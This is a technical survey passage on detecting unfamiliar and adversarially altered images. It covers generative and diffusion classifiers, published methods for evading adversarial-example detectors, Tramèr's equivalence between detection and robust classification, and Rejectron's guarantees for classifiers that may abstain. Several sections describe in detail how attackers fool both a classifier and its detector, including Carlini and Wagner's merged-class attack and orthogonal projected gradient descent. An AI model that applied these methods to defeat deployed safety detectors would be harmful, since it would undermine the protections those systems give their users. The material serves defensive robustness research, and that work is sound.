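The table shows the effect of β, a number that sets how much weight training gives to the labels relative to modelling the images. Mackowiak and colleagues used a two-sided test like the one described above. Detection is the probability that the test ranks a corrupted photograph as less typical than a clean one, averaged over 15 kinds of corruption such as blur and fog. Guessing would give 50%.

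| Weight on labels (β) | Accuracy | Bits per value | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (images only) | – | 2.6 | 78% |
| 1 | 67.3% | 4.3 | 68% |
| 2 | 71.7% | 6.1 | 74% |
| 8 | 74.6% | 12.4 | 66% |
| 32 | 76.2% | 22.7 | 56% |
| Ordinary network (ResNet-50) | 77.4% | – | – |

The classifier could come within about a point of an ordinary network's accuracy, but at that setting its detector was not much better than guessing. Mackowiak and colleagues prefer β = 2, which lowers accuracy by 5.7 points. Even then, detection varied widely with the type of image. It was 95% for random noise and 97% for fog, but only 31% for snow, so the model usually ranked snowy photographs as more typical than clean ones. People can still label most of these pictures, so rejecting them isn't always right, but a developer couldn't rely on the score to match what a person finds odd.

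Mackowiak and colleagues also measured how much an attacker has to change a photograph to get a chosen wrong label. The generative classifier required changes about twice as large as ResNet-50 did. Fooling the detector too required even larger changes, and in some settings the detector kept working. But all nine attack settings were variants of a single gradient method, and none was the boundary attack that had beaten the CIFAR-10 system of Fetaya and colleagues. Mackowiak and colleagues conclude that the resistance to attack seen on digits does not carry over to ImageNet. Their network has about twice as many weights as ResNet-50 and takes about twice the computation per image.

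### The likelihood hidden in an ordinary classifier

A developer does not necessarily need a special architecture. Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, pointed out that the scores of any classifier can define a likelihood. Write $o_y(x)$ for the score of class $y$, and treat $e^{o_y(x)}$ as proportional to the joint probability of the image and the label. Summing over the labels gives

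$$\log p(x) = \log \sum_y e^{o_y(x)} - \log C,$$

where $C$ is the constant that makes the probabilities of all images add up to one. The first term is known as the logsumexp of the scores, and its negative is the energy of the image. Dividing the joint probability by $p(x)$ gives back the ordinary softmax, so the labels do not change.

In the earlier example with scores of 2, 1 and 0, the logsumexp is 2.41. Lowering all three scores by ten lowers it to −7.59, so the image becomes 22,000 times less likely. Nobody can compute $C$, because it is a sum over every possible image. But $C$ is the same for all images, so it doesn't affect comparisons between them.

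In an ordinary classifier, this number means little because training doesn't constrain the overall level of the scores. Grathwohl and colleagues therefore add a second objective that raises the logsumexp for real images and lowers it for images the model rates as likely. The program finds those images by starting from static or an image it stored earlier and taking 20 steps, each of which raises the logsumexp and adds a little noise. The resulting images serve as negatives, as a generator's images do for a GAN's discriminator, but the method needs no second network. It also resembles the noise training with a search described earlier, except that a search can continue from stored images over many rounds of training.

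The resulting model, JEM, was 92.9% accurate on CIFAR-10, compared with 95.8% for a standard network of the same type. Most of the gap came from leaving out a common component, which Grathwohl and colleagues later found they could have kept. The table shows how well several scores separated CIFAR-10 test images from other images. Each number is the probability that a CIFAR-10 image scores higher than one of the other images.

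| Model and score | House numbers | A hundred other classes | Faces | Blends of CIFAR-10 pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glow, likelihood | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| JEM, likelihood | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| JEM, flatness of the likelihood | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| JEM, softmax confidence | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| Standard network, softmax confidence | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.77 |

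JEM's likelihood, $p(x)$, no longer ranked house numbers above CIFAR-10 pictures. But JEM's softmax confidence, which $p(x)$ was supposed to improve on, did better than $p(x)$ in every column.

The "flatness" score is another attempt to measure typicality. Grathwohl and colleagues reasoned that an image with high likelihood outside the typical set should sit on a sharp peak, so they penalised images where the log-likelihood has a steep slope. This worked well for JEM, but the reasoning doesn't hold in general. For a standard normal distribution, the slope is zero at the origin and about 55 at a typical sample, so the score would rank the origin as the most typical point. The score was also unreliable for Glow, reaching 0.95 on house numbers but only 0.29 on faces.

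JEM did better against fooling images. Starting from noise, Grathwohl and colleagues searched for images that a model labelled "car" with more than 90% confidence. The images they found for the standard network were shapeless noise, while those for JEM had visible parts of cars. JEM also resisted altered photographs much better than the standard network, even when the attacker could use JEM's gradients. For many sizes of change, however, it did worse than the best adversarially trained networks.

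Training was the main obstacle. Each of the 20 search steps takes about as much computation as an ordinary training step, and runs regularly diverged, so Grathwohl and colleagues had to restart them with different settings. *Generative Robust Classification* (Yin, 2022) combined the approach with adversarial training. The resulting classifier matched an adversarially trained softmax classifier on clean images and on changes up to the size used in training, and did much better on larger changes. Yin recommends it mainly for problems with few classes.

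### Diffusion models as classifiers

Diffusion models can also classify images. During training, such a model receives a picture with random noise added, together with the picture's label, and learns to predict the noise. To classify a new image, the system adds noise to it and lets the model predict that noise under each possible label. A photograph of a dog is easier to clean up with the label "dog" than with the label "truck". The system chooses the label with the lowest average error,

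$$\hat{y} = \arg\min_y \; \mathbb{E}_{t,\,\varepsilon} \left\lVert \varepsilon - \varepsilon_\theta(x_t, t, y) \right\rVert^2,$$

where $x_t$ is the image with noise $\varepsilon$ added at strength $t$, and $\varepsilon_\theta$ is the model's prediction. With suitable weights, this error gives a bound on $-\log p(x|y)$, so the method is an approximate form of Bayes' rule for equally common classes.

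The method is slow because it has to average the error over many noisy copies of the image for every label. With 100 copies per label, classifying one image takes 1,000 runs of the network for ten classes and 100,000 for the thousand ImageNet classes, while an ordinary classifier needs one run.

*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) cites earlier work finding that diffusion classifiers make errors similar to people's, rely less on misleading cues such as backgrounds, and resist adversarial attacks. Resistance to attacks is hard to measure because an adaptive attack has to follow gradients through hundreds of runs of a large network and average over repeated attempts to account for random noise. An attack that takes shortcuts may fail only because it is weak. Schott and colleagues raised a similar concern about analysis by synthesis, whose search for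 the closest image prevents the usual calculation of gradients.

Recent work has mostly used diffusion models to improve ordinary classifiers instead. According to *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, the competitive entries on RobustBench, a public ranking of classifiers by robustness to attack, still rely on adversarial training. The paper adds images generated by a diffusion model to the training set and also trains the classifier's internal features to match the diffusion model's. Together, these steps made classifiers more robust on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet without adding computation after training. *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers* (2025) trains a classifier on a diffusion model's internal features and reports good robustness without adversarial training at that stage.

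Neither of these classifiers estimates $p(x)$, so they can't use likelihood to decide when to abstain. A diffusion classifier that works by Bayes' rule does have a likelihood estimate, but its label depends only on which class gives the lowest denoising error, and some class always does, even for a grid of static. The developer could also set an upper limit on the error. That limit might reject static, but a blank image is probably easy to denoise under any label, so it would pass, just as the all-black image passes a lower limit on likelihood.

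## Attacks on detectors of adversarial inputs

A likelihood score describes a whole image, and an attacker's changes to a photograph can be too small to affect the score much. In 2016 and 2017, several research groups instead built detectors that check for signs of tampering, so that the system can abstain when it finds them. These detectors don't check for a lack of realism, because an altered photograph usually still looks like a clear photograph to people. Their designers hoped that detecting an alteration would be easier than labelling the altered image correctly.

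### What the early detectors measured

Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017), in *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, attached a small side network to a classifier. The side network takes the output of one of the classifier's middle layers and estimates the probability that the image has been altered. To train it, they froze the classifier's weights, made an altered copy of every training image, and taught the side network to tell copies from originals. People could not see the changes, but on CIFAR-10 the side network was over 90% accurate (guessing would give 50%) against every attack that cut the classifier's accuracy below 10%.

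*Adversarial Examples Detection in Deep Networks with Convolutional Filter Statistics* (Li and Li, 2016) used simpler measurements. Each filter in a convolutional layer responds to a small pattern wherever it occurs in the image. The detector summarised each filter's responses by their extremes, their quartiles and a measure of how far they differed from the responses to normal photographs. The image then went through a chain of simple classifiers, one per layer. If a classifier labelled the image normal with high confidence, the chain accepted it, and otherwise the image went on to the next classifier. The chain was 83% accurate on ImageNet photographs with one network and 91% with a deeper one.

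Li and Li had found another statistic that separated altered images from normal ones with over 99% accuracy. They abandoned it because it measured activity that has almost no effect on the label, so an attacker who knew about the detector could remove the evidence without spoiling the attack. They expected their final detector to be harder to attack because its statistics provide no usable gradient.

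In *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2017) detected altered images using principal components, which are directions in pixel space ranked by how much the training images vary along them. Photographs vary very little along the last components, and altered images had unusually uneven values there. A score based on this unevenness ranked an altered CIFAR-10 image above a clean one 92.8% of the time when the attack took many small steps, and 100% when it took one large step. Hendrycks and Gimpel also tried to evade their own detector by penalising unusual values during the attack. The attack failed on every MNIST digit and on 92% of CIFAR-10 photographs, though they warned that future attacks might bypass the detector completely.

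### Ten detectors and three levels of knowledge

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven papers, including these three, on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They considered attackers with different amounts of knowledge:

- **Zero knowledge:** the attacker fools the classifier without knowing that there is a detector.
- **Perfect knowledge:** the attacker has the weights of both the classifier and the detector, and can mount an adaptive attack.
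- **Limited knowledge:** the attacker knows what kind of detector it is and how the developer trained it, but has neither its weights nor the exact training data. The attacker trains a substitute and attacks that.

Their basic attack looks for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label. It minimises

$$\lVert x' - x \rVert^2 + c\,\ell(x'),$$

where $x$ is the original image, $x'$ is the altered one, and $\ell$ falls as the wrong label's score overtakes the others. The number $c$ sets the balance between a small change and a successful one.

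To attack a detector at the same time, Carlini and Wagner merged it with the classifier. Let $Z_i(x)$ be the classifier's score for class $i$, and let $D(x)$ be a detector score that is positive when the detector rejects the image. They added an extra class with the score

$$(D(x) + 1)\,\max_i Z_i(x).$$

If the highest class score is 10, the extra class gets 12 and wins when $D(x)$ is 0.2, but gets 8 and loses when $D(x)$ is −0.2. The attacker can treat the merged system as an ordinary classifier with one more class. Whenever the merged system returns one of the original labels, the detector has accepted the image.

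The table gives results for three of the detectors. Distances are total distances, measured as before and averaged over successful attacks.

| Detector | Images | Zero-knowledge attacks caught | Distance needed without the detector | Distance needed with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra class for altered images | MNIST | 98.5% | 2.05 | 2.26 |
| Side network of Metzen and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 81%, with 28% of clean images rejected | 0.169 | 0.227 |
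| Disagreement between randomised versions of the classifier | MNIST | 75% | 2.05 | 3.68 |

The extra class for adversarial inputs caught almost everything when the attacker ignored it. An attacker with perfect knowledge of the system succeeded every time, with changes only 10% larger. An attacker with limited knowledge did nearly as well, since 98% of attacks on a substitute also worked on the real system. Five of the ten detectors added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images. On CIFAR-10, Carlini and Wagner could defeat all ten with changes too small to see.

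Six of the detectors did much worse than believed even against an attacker who did not try to evade them, because Carlini and Wagner used a stronger attack than the original papers had. One of these detectors estimated how likely the classifier's internal features were. On CIFAR-10, it gave 80% of the altered images a higher likelihood than the photographs they came from.

The principal-component result depended on MNIST's border pixels, which are nearly always black. Typical attacks leave faint marks there, and the detector was measuring those marks. On CIFAR-10, Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference between adversarial and normal images. An attacker can also avoid changing the last principal components.

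On CIFAR-10, the first stage of Li and Li's detector caught 56% of altered images but also rejected 40% of clean ones. Carlini and Wagner report that the full chain of stages rejected 98% of clean images, but this figure may be unfair because the chain they describe rejects an image if any stage does. Li and Li's chain accepts an image as soon as one stage classifies it as normal with confidence.

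Carlini and Wagner's attacks on the randomised detector show how easily a tester can overrate a defence by stopping after one failed attack. They first tried the merged-classifier attack, but the detector still caught 60% of the images. They then searched for changes that would fool many randomised versions of the network at once, and succeeded 98% of the time.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) recommends that researchers test a detector with strong, multi-step attacks, attack it with full knowledge of how it works, and use datasets besides MNIST. It also recommends reporting how many clean images the detector rejects, because a detector can catch every attack by rejecting every image. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) likewise recommends testing a defence with an adaptive attack designed after the defence is final.

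Many researchers followed this advice, but often with attacks that were too weak. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) describes successful attacks on thirteen published defences that had already been tested with adaptive attacks. It concludes that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because each defence needs its own. According to *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022), only a handful of the hundreds of defences proposed had lived up to their claims.

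### One more condition for the attacker

An attacker needs an image that the classifier mislabels, and if there is also a detector, the image must pass that too. Adding a detector without changing the classifier therefore never gives the attacker more images to choose from, and usually leaves fewer.

A detector can reduce the number of adversarial examples and still leave many. Roughly 10^1466 images differ from a small photograph by at most one level in each pixel value. Suppose the classifier mislabels 1% of them and the detector misses only one in 10^100 of those. About 10^1364 images would still fool both, and the attacker needs only one, though the difficulty is in finding it.

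Fooling both the classifier and the detector can be hard because a change that helps fool the classifier may also make the detector more likely to flag the image. Metzen and colleagues tested an attack that followed a weighted mixture of the classifier's and detector's gradients and could change each pixel value by at most one level out of 255. With 30% or 40% of the weight on the detector, its accuracy fell almost to chance, while the classifier's accuracy stayed below 30%. Other weights worked less well.

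Bryniarski, Carlini and colleagues (2021), in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, avoid choosing a weight between fooling the classifier and evading the detector. Each step of their attack works on only one of these goals, and they remove the part of the step that would affect the other. Suppose that, in two dimensions, the classifier's gradient points along (1, 0) and the detector's along (−0.6, 0.8). Following the detector's gradient would partly undo the progress against the classifier. Moving along (0, 0.8) instead makes the detector more likely to accept the image and, for small steps, preserves that progress. The attack reduced the accuracy of four recent detection defences to 0%, and the detectors caught none of the attacks.

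### Turning a detector into a classifier

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that detection cannot be much easier than robust classification in one important sense. The proof starts with a system that can either label an image or reject it. Tramèr calls the system robust on an image $x$ at distance ε if it labels $x$ correctly and either correctly labels or rejects every image within ε of $x$.

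From any such system, he builds a classifier that never rejects. Given a possibly altered image $\hat{x}$, the classifier works as follows:

1. Run the detector on $\hat{x}$. If it gives a label, return that label.
2. If it rejects $\hat{x}$, search all images within ε/2 of $\hat{x}$ for one that the detector accepts, and return the label of that image.
3. If there is no such image, return a random label.

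This classifier is correct whenever the attacker has moved $x$ by at most ε/2. The search then always finds an image, because the original $x$ is within the search area and the detector accepts it. Any image the search finds is at most ε/2 from $\hat{x}$, which is at most ε/2 from $x$, so that image is at most ε from $x$. The detector gives no wrong labels within that distance.

For a one-dimensional example, let each image be a point on a line. A photograph of a cat is at 10, and ε is 4, so the detector has to return "cat" or reject everywhere from 6 to 14. Suppose it behaves like this:

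| Position | Below 9 | 9 to 11 | 11 to 14 | Above 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector's output | Reject | "Cat" | Reject | "Dog" |

An attacker moves the photograph to 12, a distance of ε/2. The detector rejects it, so the new classifier searches from 10 to 14. The detector accepts only points between 10 and 11 in that range, and the classifier correctly returns "cat". If the attacker moves the photograph to 13.5, the detector correctly rejects it, but the search runs from 11.5 to 15.5 and finds only points labelled "dog", so the classifier is wrong. The guarantee therefore covers only moves of up to ε/2.

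Conversely, a classifier that is robust at distance 2 can be turned into a detector that is robust at distance 4. The detector accepts a point only if the classifier gives the same label everywhere within 2 of it. If an attacker moves the cat from 10 to 14, the point 12 is within 2 of both. The robust classifier labels 12 as "cat", so the detector can't accept 14 as a dog.

Neither construction is practical. For a small colour photograph, trying just two levels for each colour value would require checking about 10^925 images. Following gradients is faster but may miss the accepted image. Tramèr's result therefore doesn't rule out that detection is easier for a computer with limited time.

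He argues that even an impractical classifier would be surprising, because nobody knows how to gain robustness by using more computation. Adversarial training can already reach 100% accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 training images, which suggests that robustness is limited by a lack of data. But his construction uses no more training data than the detector did.

Readers can use this to check a detector paper. They can add up the share of clean images the system mislabels, the share it wrongly rejects and the share of attacks it misses, then subtract the total from 100%. This gives a lower limit on the system's accuracy under attack, counting rejected attacks as correct. Readers can then compare that limit with the accuracy of the best classifiers under attack at half the distance. For example, one detector for CIFAR-10 had rates of 5%, 20% and 19% at a distance of 4, which gives a lower limit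 of 56%. The best classifier Tramèr knew of had 10% accuracy at a distance of 2.

Tramèr made this comparison for 14 published detectors, and the results reported for 12 of them implied a classifier far better than any known. The 12 included the principal-component detector of Hendrycks and Gimpel and the likelihood test that Li, Bradshaw and Sharma added to their generative classifiers. The results for the likelihood test implied a classifier with at least 80% accuracy, when the best classifiers had 44%. None of the papers claimed a breakthrough in classification, so it is more likely that the detectors were tested against weak attacks. However, many of the papers tested only fixed attacks, and Tramèr interpreted their results as claims about all attacks, so some authors may have meant to claim less.

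For systems with mathematically proven robustness, results for detection and classification match closely. On CIFAR-10, a detector had a proven accuracy of 37% when an attacker could change each pixel value by up to 8 levels out of 255, and a classifier had 39% when the attacker could change each value by half as much, up to 4 levels.

### Noise lies outside the theorem

Tramèr's definition covers only images within ε of a correctly labelled one, and static is much farther away. A random 32×32 colour grid, with values from 0 to 1, is typically about 16 units from a plain grey picture and farther from any other given image. The largest distance for CIFAR-10 in Tramèr's survey is 4 by the same measure. A system could therefore satisfy his definition and still label all static "cat". It could also reject all static and still fail on every slightly altered photograph. In the one-dimensional example,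 rejecting everything beyond 1,000 would not help to label points near 10. The theorem therefore gives no reason to think that rejecting static is hard.

Some evidence suggests that unrealistic inputs are easier to detect than subtly altered photographs. Li and Li trained their detector only on subtly altered photographs, then tested it on the fooling images that Nguyen and colleagues had evolved. It was 97% accurate because the images' statistics were so different from those of photographs. But Nguyen and colleagues had not evolved the images to pass the detector. Hein and colleagues provide a better test, since they directly attacked the network produced by their search-based noise training. It resisted altered noise far better than altered photographs, although scaled and clipped noise could still fool the version trained on house numbers.

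Detectors of unfamiliar inputs more often have to reject realistic photographs of subjects outside the classifier's classes, such as a flower shown to a classifier of animals and vehicles. An attacker can alter the flower photograph so that the detector accepts it, or alter a familiar picture so that the detector rejects it. Tramèr's theorem covers neither attack, because none of the classifier's labels is correct for the flower and his definition allows a detector to reject any altered photograph.

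Both attacks work in practice. *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2025) cites earlier work in which altering familiar or unfamiliar images significantly reduced detection accuracy. The adversarially trained discriminator described earlier only partly resisted these attacks. *Leveraging Perturbation Robustness to Enhance Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) observes that small changes shift a detector's score more for unfamiliar images than for familiar ones. The paper uses this difference to improve detection, but the difference also makes it easier for an attacker to disguise an unfamiliar image.

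### Detectors trained against adaptive attacks

A developer can train a detector on attacks designed to fool it. When Metzen and colleagues did this, their side network stayed above 70% accuracy however the attacker weighted fooling the classifier against fooling the detector. Carlini and Wagner broke a version trained without such attacks. More recent papers extend the idea, including *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (2024), which describes the training as a game between attacker and detector, and *HALO* (2025), which trains for robust classification and robust detection of unfamiliar inputs together.

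Yin, Kolouri and Rohde (2019), in *GAT*, train a separate detector for each class. If the classifier labels an image "cat", the cat detector decides whether it is a real picture of a cat or an altered picture of something else. The detector $d_k$ for class $k$ minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \notin k}\left[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \epsilon} L(d_k(x+\delta), 0)\right] + \mathbb{E}_{x \in k}\left[L(d_k(x), 1)\right],$$

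where $L$ is the penalty for a wrong answer. The first term takes pictures of other classes, finds the small change $\delta$ that best fools the detector, and trains it to answer 0. The second trains it to answer 1 for unaltered pictures of its own class. The detectors can also replace the classifier, with the highest score deciding the label.

Yin and colleagues attacked this system with full knowledge of how it worked. Their most effective attack on the version with a separate classifier first made the classifier give a wrong label, then tried to fool the detector, returning to the classifier whenever the correct label came back. The version that used only the detectors was more robust. With thresholds that accepted 95% of clean images, an attacker had to change CIFAR-10 photographs by an average of 1.5 to get past the detectors, compared with 1.1 for the best detector in Carlini and Wagner's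 study.

The detectors also did well on nonsense images. Yin and colleagues started from noise and searched for images with high scores. The images they found for an adversarially trained softmax classifier were unrecognisable, while the ones they found for their own system had clear features of the class.

However, Tramèr's survey gives reason to doubt the robustness figures. It finds that they imply at least 90% accuracy at a distance where the best classifiers had 66%. For a thorough evaluation, Yin and colleagues themselves refer readers to the 2020 study that circumvented thirteen defences.

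Recent papers more often test their detectors against attacks designed to fool them. *USAD* (2026) gives the attacker full access to both the classifier and the detector. *GeoDetect* (2026) includes the detector's score in the attack on vision-language models, but the final test uses reference images that the attacker did not have.

Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) provide the most informative recent figures in *Learning to Verify*. They leave the classifier unchanged and train a second network, the verifier, to recover the true label from images that fool the classifier and are also designed to fool the verifier. The system rejects an image if the verifier assigns too low a probability to the classifier's label. They set the thresholds to reject about 5% of clean images.

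The table shows how many successful attacks on the CIFAR-10 classifier also got past each detector. Each attack targeted the detector in its row and could change each pixel value by up to 8 levels out of 255.

| Detector | Attacks that got past it |
|---|---|
| Top softmax percentage | 99% |
| Energy (the negative logsumexp of the scores) | 99% |
| Distance from each class's typical features | 100% |
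| New verifier | 57% |
| New verifier, trained without attacks on itself | Nearly 100% |

The first three scores are also commonly used to detect unfamiliar inputs. Under attack, they nearly always rated an altered image as more trustworthy than a clean one.

The verifier is an improvement, but more than half of the attacks still got past it. It also did much worse against a kind of attack it had not trained on. When attacks were limited to a total distance of 3 instead of a maximum change per value, 96% got past it on CIFAR-10 and 95% on house numbers, but only 38% on STL-10, a set of larger photographs.

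These results are at least plausible by Tramèr's test. The verifier's error rates imply about 30% accuracy under attack at 8 levels, well below the 79% he gives for the best classifiers at 4 levels. For most of the older detectors that failed, the reported results implied far higher accuracy than those classifiers could reach.

Other detectors monitor the sequence of images that a user submits, because an attacker without the model's weights usually has to try many similar ones. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality and Robust Similarity* (2026) reports that an adaptive attack got past such a detector, but only by adding a lot of noise, which the paper considers a defeat for the attacker. This is a defeat only if the image has to look unaltered, which isn't necessary for unlocking a stolen phone, for example.

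## Guarantees for a classifier that may abstain

A mathematical proof can show that a detector resists every attack that fits the proof's assumptions, not just the attacks someone has tried. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) proves a result of this kind for classifiers that may abstain. The test images can be anything, including altered photographs and static. But the classifier has to see a whole batch of unlabelled test images before it answers, and the theorem limits only how often it is wrong.

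Other researchers have proved narrower results. Their certificates guarantee that a network's confidence stays low on every image within a stated distance of a particular image, such as a grid of noise.

### Errors and false rejections

In the setting of Goldwasser and colleagues, labelled training images come from a distribution $P$, such as the ordinary photographs that users send. The test images come from any other distribution $Q$, or an adversary picks them with full knowledge of the classifier. The learner produces a classifier $h$ and a set $S$ of inputs that it is willing to label. If $f(x)$ is the true label, the two quantities that matter are

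$$\text{err} = \Pr_{x \sim Q}[h(x) \neq f(x) \text{ and } x \in S], \qquad \text{rej} = \Pr_{x \sim P}[x \notin S].$$

As Kalai and Kanade (2021) point out in *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, a classifier can avoid all errors by rejecting everything, or all rejections by labelling everything. Only a guarantee on both rates is informative. (The bird-or-bicycle contest likewise limited how often a classifier could abstain on ordinary pictures.)

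The definition counts rejections of ordinary images rather than test images because the test batch might be entirely static, in which case rejecting all of it could be right. The share of test images rejected is still at most rej plus the total variation distance between $P$ and $Q$, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any set of images. If an attacker replaces 5% of ordinary images and the classifier rejects 2% of ordinary images, it rejects at most 7% of the test images.

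A classifier that can abstain still needs to examine the test images as a batch, because an attacker who finds one image that it misclassifies without abstaining can submit that image repeatedly. Goldwasser and colleagues demonstrated this with eight handwritten lower-case letters. For each letter, they made 3,000 copies of one misclassified image, imperceptibly changing a single pixel in each copy. SelectiveNet, a network trained to abstain, had an error rate of 76.8% on a test set containing such copies, compared with 0.8% on one containing capital letters. Goldwasser and colleagues then trained a second classifier to tell test images from training images and rejected those it identified as test images. With a suitable threshold, this kept both errors and false rejections low, although thousands of nearly identical images are about the easiest cluster to detect.

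### How the algorithm decides what to reject

Their main algorithm, Rejectron, works as follows:

1. Train an ordinary classifier $h$ on the labelled images.
2. Search the same family of classifiers for a rival $c$ that agrees with $h$ on the training images but disagrees with it on as many of the accepted test images as possible.
3. If they disagree on no more than a share ε of the test batch, stop.
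4. Otherwise, reject every input on which $c$ and $h$ disagree, and return to step 2.

Here ε is a tolerance for errors, not the size of an attack. Each round rejects more than a share ε of the batch, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds. The search can use ordinary training. Given $n$ training images, the program makes $n+1$ copies of each with the label $h$ gives it, and one copy of each accepted test image with the opposite of $h$'s label. It then looks for the classifier with the fewest errors on this artificial dataset. Because of the copies, disagreeing with $h$ on a single training image adds more errors than disagreeing on all the test images could remove.

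Suppose the inputs are numbers, and the true classifier outputs "yes" inside some interval and "no" outside it. The training data have "yes" at 4, 5 and 6, and "no" at 1, 2, 8 and 9. The ordinary classifier outputs "yes" only from 4 to 6. The ten numbers in the test batch are 1.5, 3, 4.5, 5.2, 5.8, 7.0, 7.1, 7.2, 7.3 and 20.

The interval from 2.5 to 7.5 also fits the training data, but it classifies five test numbers differently: 3 and the four just above 7. With ε set to 10%, Rejectron rejects everything from 2.5 up to 4 and from just above 6 to 7.5. In the next round, every interval that fits the training data classifies the other five test numbers the same way, so the algorithm stops, and its answers for those five must be correct.

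The batch matters more when the training data contain no "yes". Suppose the answer is "no" at every whole number from 1 to 20, so the ordinary classifier always answers "no". Of 100 test numbers, 40 lie between 3.1 and 3.2, and there are three in each of the other gaps and three beyond each end. Answering "yes" on a short interval between 3 and 4 would also fit the training data, but it would change 40 answers. With ε at 5%, Rejectron rejects those 40 numbers. Any other interval that fits can change at most three answers, so the algorithm stops, having made at most three errors.

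The classifier rejects 3.15 because 39 other test numbers are close to it. If 3.15 had been the only test number between 3 and 4, the classifier would have answered "no". Goldwasser and colleagues give the practical example of lung scans of a new disease, where each scan may look normal alone but the group stands out.

### The theorem and its sample sizes

The bound depends on the VC dimension $d$ of the family of classifiers. This dimension is the largest number of inputs that the family can label in every possible combination. For intervals, $d$ is 2, because intervals can label two numbers in all four ways, but no interval can label three increasing numbers "yes, no, yes".

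Suppose there are $n$ training images and $n$ test images, and the adversary may replace any of the test images. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the error rate on the altered batch and the rejection rate on the original one are both at most

$$\epsilon^* = \sqrt{\frac{2d}{n}\log_2 2n} + \frac{1}{n}\log_2\frac{1}{\delta},$$

provided that Rejectron uses $\epsilon^*$ as its tolerance.

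The limit on errors follows from the stopping rule. The true classifier $f$ agrees with $h$ on all the training images, so it is always a possible rival. If $h$ were wrong on more than a share ε of the batch, $f$ would disagree with $h$ on those images, and the algorithm would not have stopped. The limit on rejections holds because Rejectron never rejects a training image. Ordinary test images come from the same distribution as the training images, so a family with a small $d$ is unlikely to separate many of them from the training images by chance.

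For intervals with $\delta$ at 1%, the bound is 7.6% when $n$ is 10,000 and 0.9% when $n$ is a million, so 100 times as much data reduces it only about eightfold. If the test images came from $P$, errors would fall roughly in proportion to $d/n$, but Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the slower rate is unavoidable in general. They also prove that the classifier needs many training examples and many test examples, so a large training set can't make up for a small test batch.

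For a family with a VC dimension $d$ of a million, which is modest for a neural network, a bound of 10% requires about 6.7 billion labelled images and as many test images. With the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, the bound falls below 100% only if $d$ is less than about 1,500. Networks often do much better than such worst-case bounds suggest, but the theorem doesn't explain why.

A low error rate may also be the wrong guarantee for some applications. A bound of 7.6% permits 760 accepted mistakes in a batch of 10,000 images. That might be tolerable for a website sorting uploaded pictures, but not for a phone that unlocks by face recognition, since a thief needs only one accepted mistake to get in.

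### Undetermined inputs and unrealistic ones

Rejectron decides whether to reject an input by checking whether the classifiers that fit the training data agree on its label, and it does not measure realism. In the first interval example, 20 is far beyond all the training data, but the classifier labels it correctly because every interval that fits the data excludes it. The classifier rejects 3, which lies between two training points, because some intervals that fit the data include it and others don't. In the same way, the algorithm would label a line sketch of a bicycle if every classifier that fitted the photographs agreed on the label, and could reject a plausible photograph if they disagreed. *Selective Prediction from Agreement* (2026) uses a similar rule, abstaining when stated constraints don't determine the label, regardless of the network's confidence.

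Kalai and Kanade give an example in which looking for unfamiliar inputs would fail. Each point in a plane is labeled according to which side of a line through the origin it falls on. The training data contain a point $u$ and its mirror image $-u$, and the test batch adds another pair, $v$ and $-v$. The labels of the first pair do not determine those of the second, so the classifier must reject $v$ and $-v$. But no line through the origin separates the first pair from the second, so a detector restricted to such lines would fail. Their algorithm, Slice-and-Dice, first divides the inputs by predicted label. Within each half, a line can separate the test point from the training point.

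This theory assumes that every input has a true label, but static has no obvious one. A flexible network can fit the same photographs in many ways that label static differently, so Rejectron would probably reject much of it. A few static images in a large batch could still get labels, because the algorithm stops once the remaining disagreement is small.

### Three demanding assumptions

A phone has to respond to its owner immediately, but a website can collect a day's uploads and check them together. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that even a late warning can be useful, for instance when a hospital discovers a new disease in old scans.

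The theorem also assumes that some classifier in the family labels every training and test input correctly. Goldwasser and colleagues show that if the best classifier instead mislabels a fraction η of each set, no method can guarantee that errors and false rejections are both below $\sqrt{\eta/8}$, which is 3.5% for η = 1%. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) argues that practical models often don't fit their task exactly and have limited data, so even the strongest formal guarantees give developers little guidance.

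The third assumption is that the program can find the best rival. If the search misses a rival that disagrees with $h$, Rejectron may stop too early and keep labels it should have withheld, with no sign that anything went wrong. Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) note in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* that this kind of search is NP-hard for very simple families, which means no efficient method is known and probably none exists.

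Kalai and Kanade showed that it is sufficient to solve an easier task, learning from noisy data while almost entirely avoiding one chosen type of mistake. They also proved that no task easier than this one is sufficient. Even for rules that only check whether several features are all present, an efficient method would solve a longstanding open problem in learning theory.

*Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (2023) relaxed the requirement by letting the learner reject the whole test set. Klivans and colleagues proved that, when the training data can have any distribution, this is essentially as hard as judging each input, though it looks much easier. Rejecting a whole set requires detecting some difference between test and training data, and their method amplifies that difference until it is large enough to judge single inputs by.

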